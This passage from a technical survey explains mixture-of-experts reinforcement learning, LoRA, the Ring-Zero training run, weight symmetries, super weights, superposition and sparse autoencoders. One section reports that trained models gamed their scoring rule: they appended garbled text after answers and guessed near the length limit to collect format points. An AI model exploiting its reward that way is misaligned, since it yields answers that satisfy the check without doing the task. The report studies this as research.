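*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) prevents this with rollout routing replay (R3). The inference engine records which experts it used for each token at each layer, and the training engine uses the same ones. The training engine still computes how much weight each chosen expert gets, so the router can keep learning. *Relax* (2026), a paper on training software, tested R3 on a 30-billion-parameter model. R3 reduced the disagreement between the engines by about 38%, but the model's scores followed the same course with and without it.

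Replay is also easy to get wrong. Jiang describes a bug in which the inference software made extra copies of busy experts and recorded the copies' numbers instead of the originals'. Training then adjusted different experts from the ones that had generated the text.

Even correct replay keeps the gradient on expert 7 when the updated router might choose expert 9 for that token. *PR2* (2026) warns that this can stop experts from learning just as the router begins to favour them. *Router Drift Control* (2026) instead lets the router choose freely and drops the attempts whose expert choices have changed the most.

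### Long attempts and asynchronous training

If the training engine waits for a complete batch, one very long attempt can leave most of the processors idle. Ring-1T's training system avoids this with a scheduling method called C3PO++. The inference engine works on a large pool of attempts until the finished ones add up to a fixed number of tokens. The training engine then updates the weights using only the finished attempts. Unfinished attempts stay in the pool, and the updated model continues them from where they stopped. The system discards any attempt still unfinished after too many updates.

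The method made the writing phase about 2.5 times as fast and the whole step about 1.5 times as fast, so writing must have taken up a little over half of each step before. Scores during training and on benchmarks stayed close to those without the method.

The drawback is that several versions of the model may have written different parts of one attempt. Training for a later model, described in inclusionAI's *Ring-2.6-1T*, goes further by running the two engines continuously. The inference engine writes new attempts while the training engine learns from earlier ones. The developers say that this asynchronous training made the process several times more efficient and that they use IcePop to keep it stable, but their model card has no measurements to support either claim.

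### Tuning with small added matrices

A cheaper approach is to freeze the model and train a small addition to it. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues published in 2022. *SAMoRA* (2026) gives the standard definition. If *W* is a frozen matrix of weights, the model uses

*W* + *BA*,

where *A* has *r* rows and as many columns as *W*, and *B* has as many rows as *W* and *r* columns. The developer chooses a small value for the rank, *r*. With *r* = 1, *B* might be the column (1, 2, 0) and *A* the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Their product is a three-by-three matrix with rows (0.1, 0, 0.3), (0.2, 0, 0.6) and (0, 0, 0). Every row is a multiple of *A*, so six numbers are enough to describe nine changes, but they can't describe just any nine changes.

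The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 8,192 rows and columns has about 67 million weights, and a rank-32 addition has about 524,000, or 0.8% as many. The backward pass still goes through the frozen weights to reach earlier layers, but the program doesn't have to compute gradients or keep Adam's running averages for the frozen weights.

Jiang puts a rank-32 addition to Kimi K2 at 32 billion parameters, about 3% of the model. If the inference engine supports LoRA, the system has to send it only these parameters after each update. Otherwise the system can add *BA* to *W* and send all the weights, which takes longer and loses some precision, though the inference engine then runs faster. A KL penalty also takes less memory with LoRA, because switching off the addition restores the original model without a second copy.

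Jiang argues that a small addition to a strong model can work better than full tuning of a weaker one. The slides present this as a design principle and don't include a controlled comparison.

### Ring-Zero

Ring-1T learned from worked examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. Tang and colleagues skipped that stage. They tuned a pretrained model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active, on mathematics problems. The model's pretraining still included text written by people.

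For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned one point for a correct answer and another for following the required format. A simple program could check answers to the early problems. Answers to the later ones could take many forms, so another language model compared the attempts with reference answers.

Training had four stages. In the first, the maximum attempt length started at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached about 64,000. This stage used a KL penalty, which most recent recipes have dropped. In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, training without it collapsed. The second stage dealt with the long-winded reasoning that resulted. Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct attempt at each problem, had the model remove redundant parts, and trained the original pretrained model on the results. The third stage was more reinforcement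 learning, without the KL penalty. The fourth taught the model to work within a low, medium or high length limit, as the prompt instructed.

The table gives the percentage of problems that the model solved on a single try, averaged over 64 runs. HMMT is a mathematics competition, like AIME, and IMOAnswerBench is a set of olympiad-style problems.

| Benchmark | First stage | After training on shortened attempts | Third stage | Third stage, longer limit in testing | GPT-5.5 |
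|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.1 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 94.1 | – |
| AIME 2025 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 91.6 | 92.3 | – |
| AIME 2026 | 84.2 | 88.1 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 98.3 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 76.7 | 81.9 | 87.4 | 90.6 | – |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 75.8 | 79.9 | 87.1 | 90.8 | 96.5 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 78.1 | 81.0 | 96.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 59.3 | 63.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 91.4 |

Tang and colleagues call these results comparable to those of frontier models, which is generous for the harder tests. Of the eight leading models they list, seven outscored theirs on every benchmark where they report scores for both. The results still show that a trillion-parameter model can become very good at competition mathematics without human-written reasoning to copy.

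The final stage slightly lowered the best scores but saved a lot of computation. On AIME 2026, the medium setting scored 90.8% and the high setting 91.4%. Across the tests, the medium setting used about 8,100 tokens per answer and the high setting about 20,800.

Size made a large difference. The trillion-parameter model solved 89% of AIME 2024 problems after 3,600 steps of the first stage, while the 104-billion-parameter model had reached 72% after 5,200 steps. Two models are too few to establish how performance depends on size in general.

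### Discovery and sharpening

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on those it could already solve occasionally. Tang and colleagues gave the model 1,024 tries at each problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. This number rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single try kept improving. They call the first period discovery and the second sharpening.

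The distinction depends partly on the number of tries. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries. If training raises the success rate to once in 1,000, that chance rises to 64%. The measure would count this as discovery, even though the model could already solve the problem. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains as unlocking dormant abilities, and they don't think reinforcement learning can supply mathematical ideas that were missing from pretraining.

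### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI also began reinforcement learning with a model that had seen no worked examples of reasoning. It trained three specialist models, one for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for software tasks and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. Training them separately let teams work in parallel. It then trained a single model on examples of all three specialists' work and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning.

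Microsoft also had trouble with mismatched engines. The foreign words that its language score discourages tended to appear when the gap between the engines' probabilities jumped. Besides penalising these words, Microsoft changed its software to remove numerical differences between the engines.

PPO leaves some tokens unclipped, which caused another problem. If a token in a bad attempt has become 50 times as likely since the model wrote it, the formula pushes its probability down 50 times as hard as usual, and a few such tokens can dominate an update. Microsoft added a second, wider limit and ignored tokens beyond it. If a run still crashed, Microsoft could restart it by training a model on the earlier run's answers.

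According to the report, the resulting gains were log-linear over thousands of steps, meaning that performance rose in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the amount of training. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps would add about as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000, so each equal gain takes twice as much training as the last. The pattern appears on three tests: AIME 2025, difficult programming problems and software repair. It can't continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum of 100%, and the finished model had already reached 97.0% on AIME 2025. Developers can use the pattern to estimate the gain from more training, but not to predict what the model will learn to do differently.

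### Behaviour the developers found afterwards

For any token, engineers can look up the probabilities from both engines, the experts that ran, the advantage, and whether IcePop excluded the token. They can't tell from these records what habits the model will acquire, so they read its attempts to find out.

Some of the habits were unwanted. Tang and colleagues found that using outcome scores in a straightforward way tended to produce disorganised reasoning that people struggled to follow. With a loose format rule, the 104-billion-parameter model added endless garbled text after its answers. The developers fixed this by giving credit only to attempts that stopped immediately after the answer. Attempts also grew longer on problems that the model already solved every time. Tang and colleagues blame a formula that doesn't divide by length, and found that doing so kept attempts from growing. Liu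 and colleagues had found almost the reverse, because in their work dividing by length encouraged long wrong answers. The same term can evidently have different effects in different training runs.

The finished trillion-parameter model wrote much more readable reasoning. An AI judge preferred its reasoning to that of four other models on 90 AIME problems, although such judges can favour tidy formatting. The model numbered its steps and compared methods without being scored on either. It also checked its work. On a problem about the volume of liquid in a tank, it compared its answer with a known formula and then went back over its integral. The smaller model had needed an extra, hand-designed score to develop numbered steps and checking. The larger model also wrote "brain fart" when it suspected a mistake and "wing it" before a guess, which Tang and colleagues attribute to internet discussions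 in the pretraining text. They illustrate these habits with selected examples and don't report how often each occurs.

They call another habit "context anxiety". When an attempt neared the length limit, the model sometimes abandoned its reasoning and guessed. Asked how many triangles are in a ten-by-ten grid with one diagonal, it started counting systematically, mentioned the time it had spent, and settled on 20. The correct answer is 110, one for each pair of horizontal and vertical lines that don't cross on the diagonal.

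The scoring rule provides a simpler explanation for the behavior than the emotion its name suggests. An attempt that runs out of space gets no points, while a wrong guess in the right format gets one point. The rule would also have rewarded planning a shorter solution from the start, so the developers could not have predicted from the rule alone which of the two habits to expect.

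## Why a single weight has no meaning on its own

The value of one weight reveals almost nothing about what a model does, partly because very different lists of weights can produce exactly the same outputs.

### Different numbers, same network

Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights and adds the results. Its activation is this total, or zero if the total is negative. This rule, called ReLU, is a simpler relative of the swish curve in Llama. Each neuron then multiplies its activation by an outgoing weight, and the output is the sum of the two products.

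Neuron A has incoming weights (1, −2) and an outgoing weight of 3. Neuron B has incoming weights (2, 1) and an outgoing weight of −1. For inputs of 4 and 1, A's total is 4 − 2 = 2, so it contributes 3 × 2 = 6. B's total is 8 + 1 = 9, so it contributes −1 × 9 = −9, and the output is 6 − 9 = −3.

If the file instead stores B first and A second, each with its own incoming and outgoing weights, all six numbers in the file change, but the contributions, now −9 and 6, still add up to −3. The output also stays the same for any other inputs. The 2025 survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* defines a symmetry in this strict sense as a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input.

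A layer with *n* neurons has *n*! possible orders, or *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Ten neurons have about 3.6 million possible orders. For the 53,248 neurons in one Llama layer, the number of orders has about 228,500 digits. People who merge separately trained models have to deal with these many possible orders, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that merging methods exploit the freedom to reorder neurons.

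ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry. If A's incoming weights double to (2, −4) and its outgoing weight halves to 1.5, its total for the same inputs doubles to 4 and its contribution is still 4 × 1.5 = 6. When the total is negative, the activation is zero either way. If a neuron also has a bias, a constant added to the total, the bias must double too (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, 2026).

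Any positive factor works, so A's outgoing weight could be 0.003 or 3,000 in a network that behaves identically. The product of each incoming weight and the outgoing weight stays the same. For A's first input, the product is 3 both before the change (1 × 3) and after it (2 × 1.5).

### Which symmetries a transformer has

A neuron in Llama has three lists of weights: *g* and *u*, which set its activation, and *d*, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. Neurons can swap places without affecting the network's output, as long as each keeps all three lists. Experts can swap places too, if the router's weights for each expert move with it.

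Doubling *u* and halving *d* doesn't change the output, because the activation is proportional to *u* · *x*. Flipping the sign of every weight in both *u* and *d* doesn't change it either. But doubling *g* and halving *d* does, because swish isn't proportional to its input. Swish(1) is 0.73, while swish(2) is 1.76, which is more than twice as much.

The residual stream has a much larger symmetry. Before a block reads the stream, the program normalises it, usually with a formula called RMSNorm:

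RMSNorm(*x*) = *x* / √(mean of the squared entries of *x* + ε) × *s*

The constant ε prevents division by zero, and *s* is a list of trained scales, one for each entry. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that RMSNorm without these scales changes only the length of its input, not its direction. An engineer can remove the scales by multiplying them into the matrices applied to the normalised stream. For example, a scale of 2 followed by a weight of 0.3 becomes a single weight of 0.6.

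After that, the engineer can rotate the whole stream. Suppose it has two entries, (3, 4), and a neuron reads it with weights (1, 2), giving 3 + 8 = 11. A rotation can turn the stream into (5, 0). The same rotation turns the neuron's weights into (2.2, 0.4), and 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4 is again 11. The stream's length is 5 in both cases, so normalisation has the same effect on both versions. If the engineer makes the matching change to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, the model's outputs stay the same, even though almost every weight is different.

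| Change to the weights | Effect on the outputs |
|---|---|
| Reorder neurons, each with its three lists | None |
| Reorder experts, each with its router weights | None |
| Double a neuron's *u* and halve its *d* | None |
| Double a neuron's *g* and halve its *d* | Changes them |
| Rotate the residual stream | None, once the scales *s* are part of the matrices |
| Rotate the activations of a layer's neurons | Changes them |

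These statements are exact, apart from rounding.

### The same weight in different texts

Even within one fixed network, a weight's effect varies because it multiplies an activation that depends on the input. In the small network, raising A's outgoing weight from 3 to 4 raises the output by 2 when the inputs are 4 and 1, and by 10 when they are 10 and 0. When the inputs are 1 and 3, A's total is −5, so its activation is zero and the output stays the same.

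In a mixture of experts, most weights have no effect most of the time, and about 95% of Ring-1T's are unused for any given token. When a weight is used, the direction of its effect can depend on later layers, so a change that makes a word more likely in one text may make it less likely in another.

A hand-built chess program like Deep Blue might store the value of a rook as a number that means the same thing in every position. A single weight in a language model has no such fixed meaning. At most, one could describe how its effect varies with the activations around it.

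### Rounding and removing weights

Models usually depend very little on the exact value of a weight. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values, and an 8-bit number only 256. Yu, Wang and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama-7B to 8 bits in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.68 to 5.83. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity of 5.68 represents about the same uncertainty as a choice among 5.68 equally likely tokens. The increase corresponds to a drop of about 2.6% in the typical probability of the correct token. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model from another developer, rose more, from 7.51 to 8.70.

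Engineers can also delete many of a model's weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Jaiswal and colleagues, which found that 30–50% of the weights in pretrained transformers could be removed without retraining, but that performance collapsed when removal passed a sharp threshold. A model can therefore hardly need most of its individual weights even though it depends heavily on them as a whole.

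Whole experts can be redundant too. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) tested OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, by removing the seven active experts with the highest router weights from one layer at a time. At five of the six layers tested, this raised the average loss by less than 0.1, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by less than 10%. At the last of the six, the average loss rose by 0.43. Most of that increase came from a minority of tokens, and the median increase was below 0.02 at all six layers.

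### Super weights

Yu and colleagues also found an exception, which they called a super weight. When they set this single weight in Llama-7B to zero, the model began to write gibberish. Its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept the super weight and removed 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

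Researchers found the super weight by running the model on one prompt and looking for a neuron whose enormous activation produced an enormous entry in the residual stream. The super weight connects the two. In Llama-7B, it belongs to neuron 7,003 of an early layer and writes to entry 3,968 of the stream. Later layers only add to the stream, so the huge entry persists through the rest of the model.

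The SwiGLU formula helps explain how such large numbers arise. When *g* · *x* is large and positive, the neuron's activation is roughly (*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*), so doubling both factors from 10 to 20 quadruples the activation from 100 to 400. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the extreme activations to a few early feed-forward blocks that amplify one direction in this way. Shi and colleagues find that they emerge in a single layer, where the normalisation scales and the feed-forward weights both contribute. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activations grow by a factor of several hundred in that layer and afterwards stay nearly the same whatever the text is about.

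Removing the super weight also changes which words the model predicts. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring the huge entry while leaving the weight at zero raised average accuracy only to 50.1%, recovering less than half of what the model had lost, so the super weight must affect the model in other ways too.

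Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removals in five models, including three that Yu and colleagues had highlighted (OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B), and perplexity rose dramatically in all five. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights and saw no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but this test can't establish that, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that a super weight need not be among the largest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) used the activation method to find four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, one of the five apparently unaffected models. Removing them reduced the model's answers to repeated fragments.

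Su and colleagues mainly studied experts. When they removed 10 of the 15,677 experts in DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, its average score on five difficult tests fell from 75.6% to 1.8%. Removing randomly chosen experts left the score at 75.5%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts were critical. They traced each one's importance to a single weight, and all three weights write to entry 940 of the residual stream. The same three experts were critical in the pretrained model and in three tuned versions, so tuning had left this part of the model in place.

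It is less clear how common individual super weights are in mixtures of experts. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) removed candidate super weights from several open models and found that only Qwen3 lost the ability to write coherently. Wesel suspects the cause is how Qwen3 balances work among its experts, but didn't test this.

An important weight also isn't necessarily useful to adjust. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 largest weights of OLMo-1B on a science quiz and froze the rest. Accuracy fell from about 61% to 25%, the level of guessing. When they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same kind of matrix, accuracy rose to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once. They argue that the large weights work together with the frozen weights around them, so changing only the large ones disrupts the arrangement.

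A super weight's importance is real, but it depends on the coordinates used to store the network's weights. Llama-7B's residual stream has 4,096 entries. A typical rotation of the stream would spread the super weight's contribution over all of them, in pieces about 1/64 as large (64 is the square root of 4,096). Deleting one piece would change neuron 7,003's contribution to the stream by only about 1/64 as much as deleting the original weight does. The rotated model would give the same answers but would no longer depend so heavily on that one number. Deleting the whole neuron, however, would do the same damage in both versions. Engineers already use rotations in this way to spread out extreme activations before rounding a model to fewer bits.

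### What training rewards

The loss in pretraining and the expected score in outcome-based tuning both depend only on the model's outputs. If two sets of weights give identical outputs, they have identical losses and scores, so neither measure can favour the set that is easier to read.

Weight decay does slightly favour smaller weights, because it pulls weights towards zero. The squares of neuron A's weights add up to 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. Doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight raises the sum to 4 + 16 + 2.25 = 22.25, so weight decay favours the original. It does not favour any particular order of neurons, or neurons that a person can follow.

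Programmers can rename every variable in a program without changing what it does, but they choose helpful names because other people will have to read the code. Training does not favor readable networks unless researchers design it to, as they do when they keep most of the weights at zero.

### From weights to neurons

A network's weights may still have meaning in combination, just as letters that mean nothing on their own form meaningful words and sentences. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a related point about a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Someone who wants to know how it works needs an explanation in terms of gears, because quantum fields would be the wrong level. Similarly, some larger part of a network might be the right level for explaining it, even if single weights are too low.

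Neurons are an obvious candidate for a unit that has meaning, because the symmetries leave them intact. Reordering moves a neuron together with all its weights. Scaling changes the sizes of those weights but not which inputs activate the neuron or what it contributes. Rotating the residual stream changes all three of the neuron's lists of weights, but not its activation on any text.

The nonlinearity keeps neurons separate from one another. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows that reordering works because the network applies the same function to each neuron separately. Mixing neurons fails for the same reason. Suppose two ReLU neurons have totals of 3 and −4, so their activations are (3, 0). The rotation that turned (3, 4) into (5, 0) turns these totals into (−1.4, −4.8). ReLU then gives (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the lost 3. Without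 the nonlinearity, an engineer could undo the rotation in the next matrix, so the choice of which combinations of activations to call neurons would be arbitrary.

*Interfaces and Modules* gives a stronger result for simple feed-forward networks. With typical weights, their only universal symmetries are reordering the neurons and any that the activation function allows, such as rescaling neurons with ReLU. Two such networks that always give the same outputs therefore have the same neurons, apart from order and scale. The result doesn't cover whole transformers, but their feed-forward blocks also apply the nonlinearity to each neuron separately.

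The residual stream has no equivalent of this. The blocks add to it and multiply it by matrices, and both operations work equally well along any set of axes. Entry 940 is therefore no more natural a unit than a mixture of entries 940 and 941. Trained models do treat some entries specially, as the super weights show. Training may cause this, since the normalisation scales act on each entry separately and Adam adjusts the step for each weight.

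*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) nevertheless rejects the neuron as the natural unit of a network, mainly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things. This does not contradict the argument from the nonlinearity, which is about computation rather than meaning. A network can compute one neuron at a time and still spread each idea across many neurons, so only experiments can settle whether individual neurons are readable.

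## Superposition and the search for features

Doubts about whether neurons are readable began with InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. For *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying its neurons and could explain most of those they examined. Some fire only for curves at a particular angle, and the researchers understood these well enough to rebuild them by setting the weights by hand. But one neuron, labelled 4e:55, fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers generated images that activated it as strongly as possible, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a property that cats and cars share. Such neurons make connections hard to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the weight between them could link any of 25 pairs of meanings.

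Neurons in small language models looked harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the interpretation of neurons. They showed GPT-4 texts on which a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, had fired, and asked it for a short explanation. They then had a model predict the neuron's activations from the explanation, and scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI's announcement reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque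 after all* puts the share interpreted in the 2023 work at 1.7%, presumably by a looser standard.

Even the best explanations were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 considered best explained. When an explanation implied that a neuron would fire, the neuron did so only 64% of the time. GPT-4 also wrote worse explanations than people did, and a short sentence can't describe a neuron with complicated behaviour.

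Nick Cammarata, who worked on both the 2020 and the 2023 studies, has since reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron. But for several years, most of the field accepted that neurons were the wrong unit of analysis and looked for a better one.

### Five features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis explains why a single neuron might respond to several features. A model has many more features to represent than it has neurons, but most features are absent from most texts. Very few tokens, for instance, refer to Martin Luther King. Features can therefore share neurons, though they interfere somewhat when two of them occur together.

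Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on networks small enough to understand completely. The network compresses a list of *n* features, *x*, into a shorter list of *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to recover the original:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

*W*ᵀ is the matrix *W* with its rows and columns swapped, and *b* is a list of biases. Each column of *W* is the direction that stands for one feature. Training lowers the loss

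*L* = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′)²,

where *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. In the artificial data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1.

The simplest case has two features and only one number to store them in. The network can store only the first feature, or it can store the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. With the second method, 0.7 means the first feature has strength 0.7, and −0.7 means the second feature does. The ReLU removes the negative value that would otherwise appear for the absent feature. The method fails only when both features are present and partly cancel.

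If each feature is present with probability *p* and both are equally important, the average losses are

forgetting one feature: *p*/3 − *p*²/4

storing both: *p*²/3

Storing two features together causes errors only when both appear, so its loss depends on *p*², while omitting a feature causes errors whenever that feature appears. At *p* = 0.1, the loss is 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for omitting. Sharing has the lower loss of the two whenever *p* is below 4/7.

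With five features and two numbers, the directions can form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and the biases are zero, the network recovers these strengths:

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
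|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a single feature clearly, with weak false signals on its two neighbours. A slightly negative bias can suppress these signals, and the network learns slightly longer directions to compensate. But in the last row, it recovers mainly feature 2, which is absent from the input. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 8% of cases, but this falls to 0.1% if each is present 1% of the time.

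### What the toy experiments found

Elhage and colleagues varied how often features occurred, how important they were and whether they tended to occur together. When all five features were always present, the network gave the two most important directions at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

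The changes between arrangements were abrupt. One experiment started with a pentagon and made one feature rarer. The other directions gradually moved towards that feature's direction. When the feature was about two and a half times as rare as at the start, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in opposite pairs. Features also formed small, regular groups in larger networks, which had 30 numbers to represent 400 features. Each feature had half a dimension in an opposite pair, two-fifths in a pentagon and three-quarters in a tetrahedron.

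Features that tended to occur together got directions at right angles where possible, which kept them from being confused, while those that never occurred together often got opposite directions. In real language, then, unrelated features might share a neuron because they rarely occur together.

Later work simplified the setting by making every feature equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that store all their features in overlapping directions from those that store only some this way and drop the rest.

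These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a large language model contains. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The researchers chose the features in the toy data themselves, whereas for a language model there is no agreed list of features to look for, or even a settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues mostly had in mind any property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network.

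A mixed neuron doesn't prove superposition either. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that can only be on or off. One of four equally common features is present at a time, and each predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, though no features overlap as they do in the pentagon. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and still got mixed neurons. According to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata now argues that superposition didn't cause the mixed neurons in the early models.

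### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, a researcher can try to recover them by finding a large set of directions that reproduces a model's activations with only a few in use at once. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small separate network that does this. The original model's weights stay fixed. For a list of activations *x*, the SAE computes the strength of each feature and then a reconstruction:

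*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

*x̂* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is a list of weights that detects feature *i*, *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction, and *c*ᵢ and *b* are biases. Training sets all of these by backpropagation, to lower

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖.

The double bars mean length. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features used. Because the penalty multiplies *f*ᵢ by the length of *d*ᵢ, shrinking *f*ᵢ and lengthening *d*ᵢ to match does not reduce it.

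The pentagon illustrates the effect of the penalty. Suppose the SAE has learned all five directions and only feature 2 is present, at strength 1. The SAE could reproduce the activations perfectly with 1 unit of direction 2, or with 1.62 units each of directions 1 and 3, which lie on either side of it. The total strength is 1 in the first case and 3.24 in the second, so training correctly favours the first. But if features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, they produce the same activations as 0.62 units of direction 2. The penalty then favours direction 2, which is wrong, so the method works only if such combinations are rare.

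The penalty also biases the strengths downwards. For a single feature with a true strength of 1 and λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest at 0.95, because the reduction in the penalty is larger than the added error.

Bricken and colleagues first applied SAEs to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, training them on 8 billion samples of its activations. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features, and the team studied one with 4,096 in detail. They argued that the typical feature in that SAE was interpretable, but the language model was tiny, and nobody yet knew whether the method would work on a commercial model.

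### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. Many features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the researchers called these dead.

| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Features left | Features for San Francisco |
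|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

One feature in the largest SAE responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE had learned only from text. Using a technique called steering, the researchers then held the feature at ten times its highest natural value while the model wrote, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

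Another feature responded to mistakes in code, including misspelled variable names and division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers raised its activation on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they lowered it on code with a mistake, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

Steering is stronger evidence than a list of matching texts because the SAE's training doesn't depend on how a direction affects the model's output. If the feature only happened to coincide with mentions of the bridge, there would be little reason for it to make the model talk about bridges.

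In the smallest SAE, 82% of the features also had no neuron in the earlier layers whose activations correlated with theirs above even 0.3. In an automated test on random samples of 100 features and 100 neurons, the features were much easier to explain than the neurons. The bridge and code features, by contrast, were chosen partly because they were clear, so they can't be taken as typical.

### Missing features and unstable lists

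Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. The remainder, up to 35%, could be noise, or it could contain features that matter. Claude could name every London borough, for example, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. But they noted that a model can represent a concept by combining features, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

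Common concepts usually had features, but rare ones often didn't. From this pattern, the researchers estimated that a concept found once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in an SAE with about a billion live features. They thought they had probably found only a small fraction of the features in the middle layer. They warned that finding all the features in every layer would take more computation than training Claude had.

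The list also depends on how researchers make it. The single San Francisco feature split into eleven narrower ones in the largest SAE, and no principle determines which level of detail is right. Repeating the training can change the list even at a fixed size, as Paulo and Belrose found in their 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams got different results from the same model, and that features were often vaguer than their labels. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

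Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. But they found similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features have some existence beyond any one model. This finding is compatible with unstable lists of features if some features recur reliably and others don't, but the instability weakens any claim that a particular list is the correct one.

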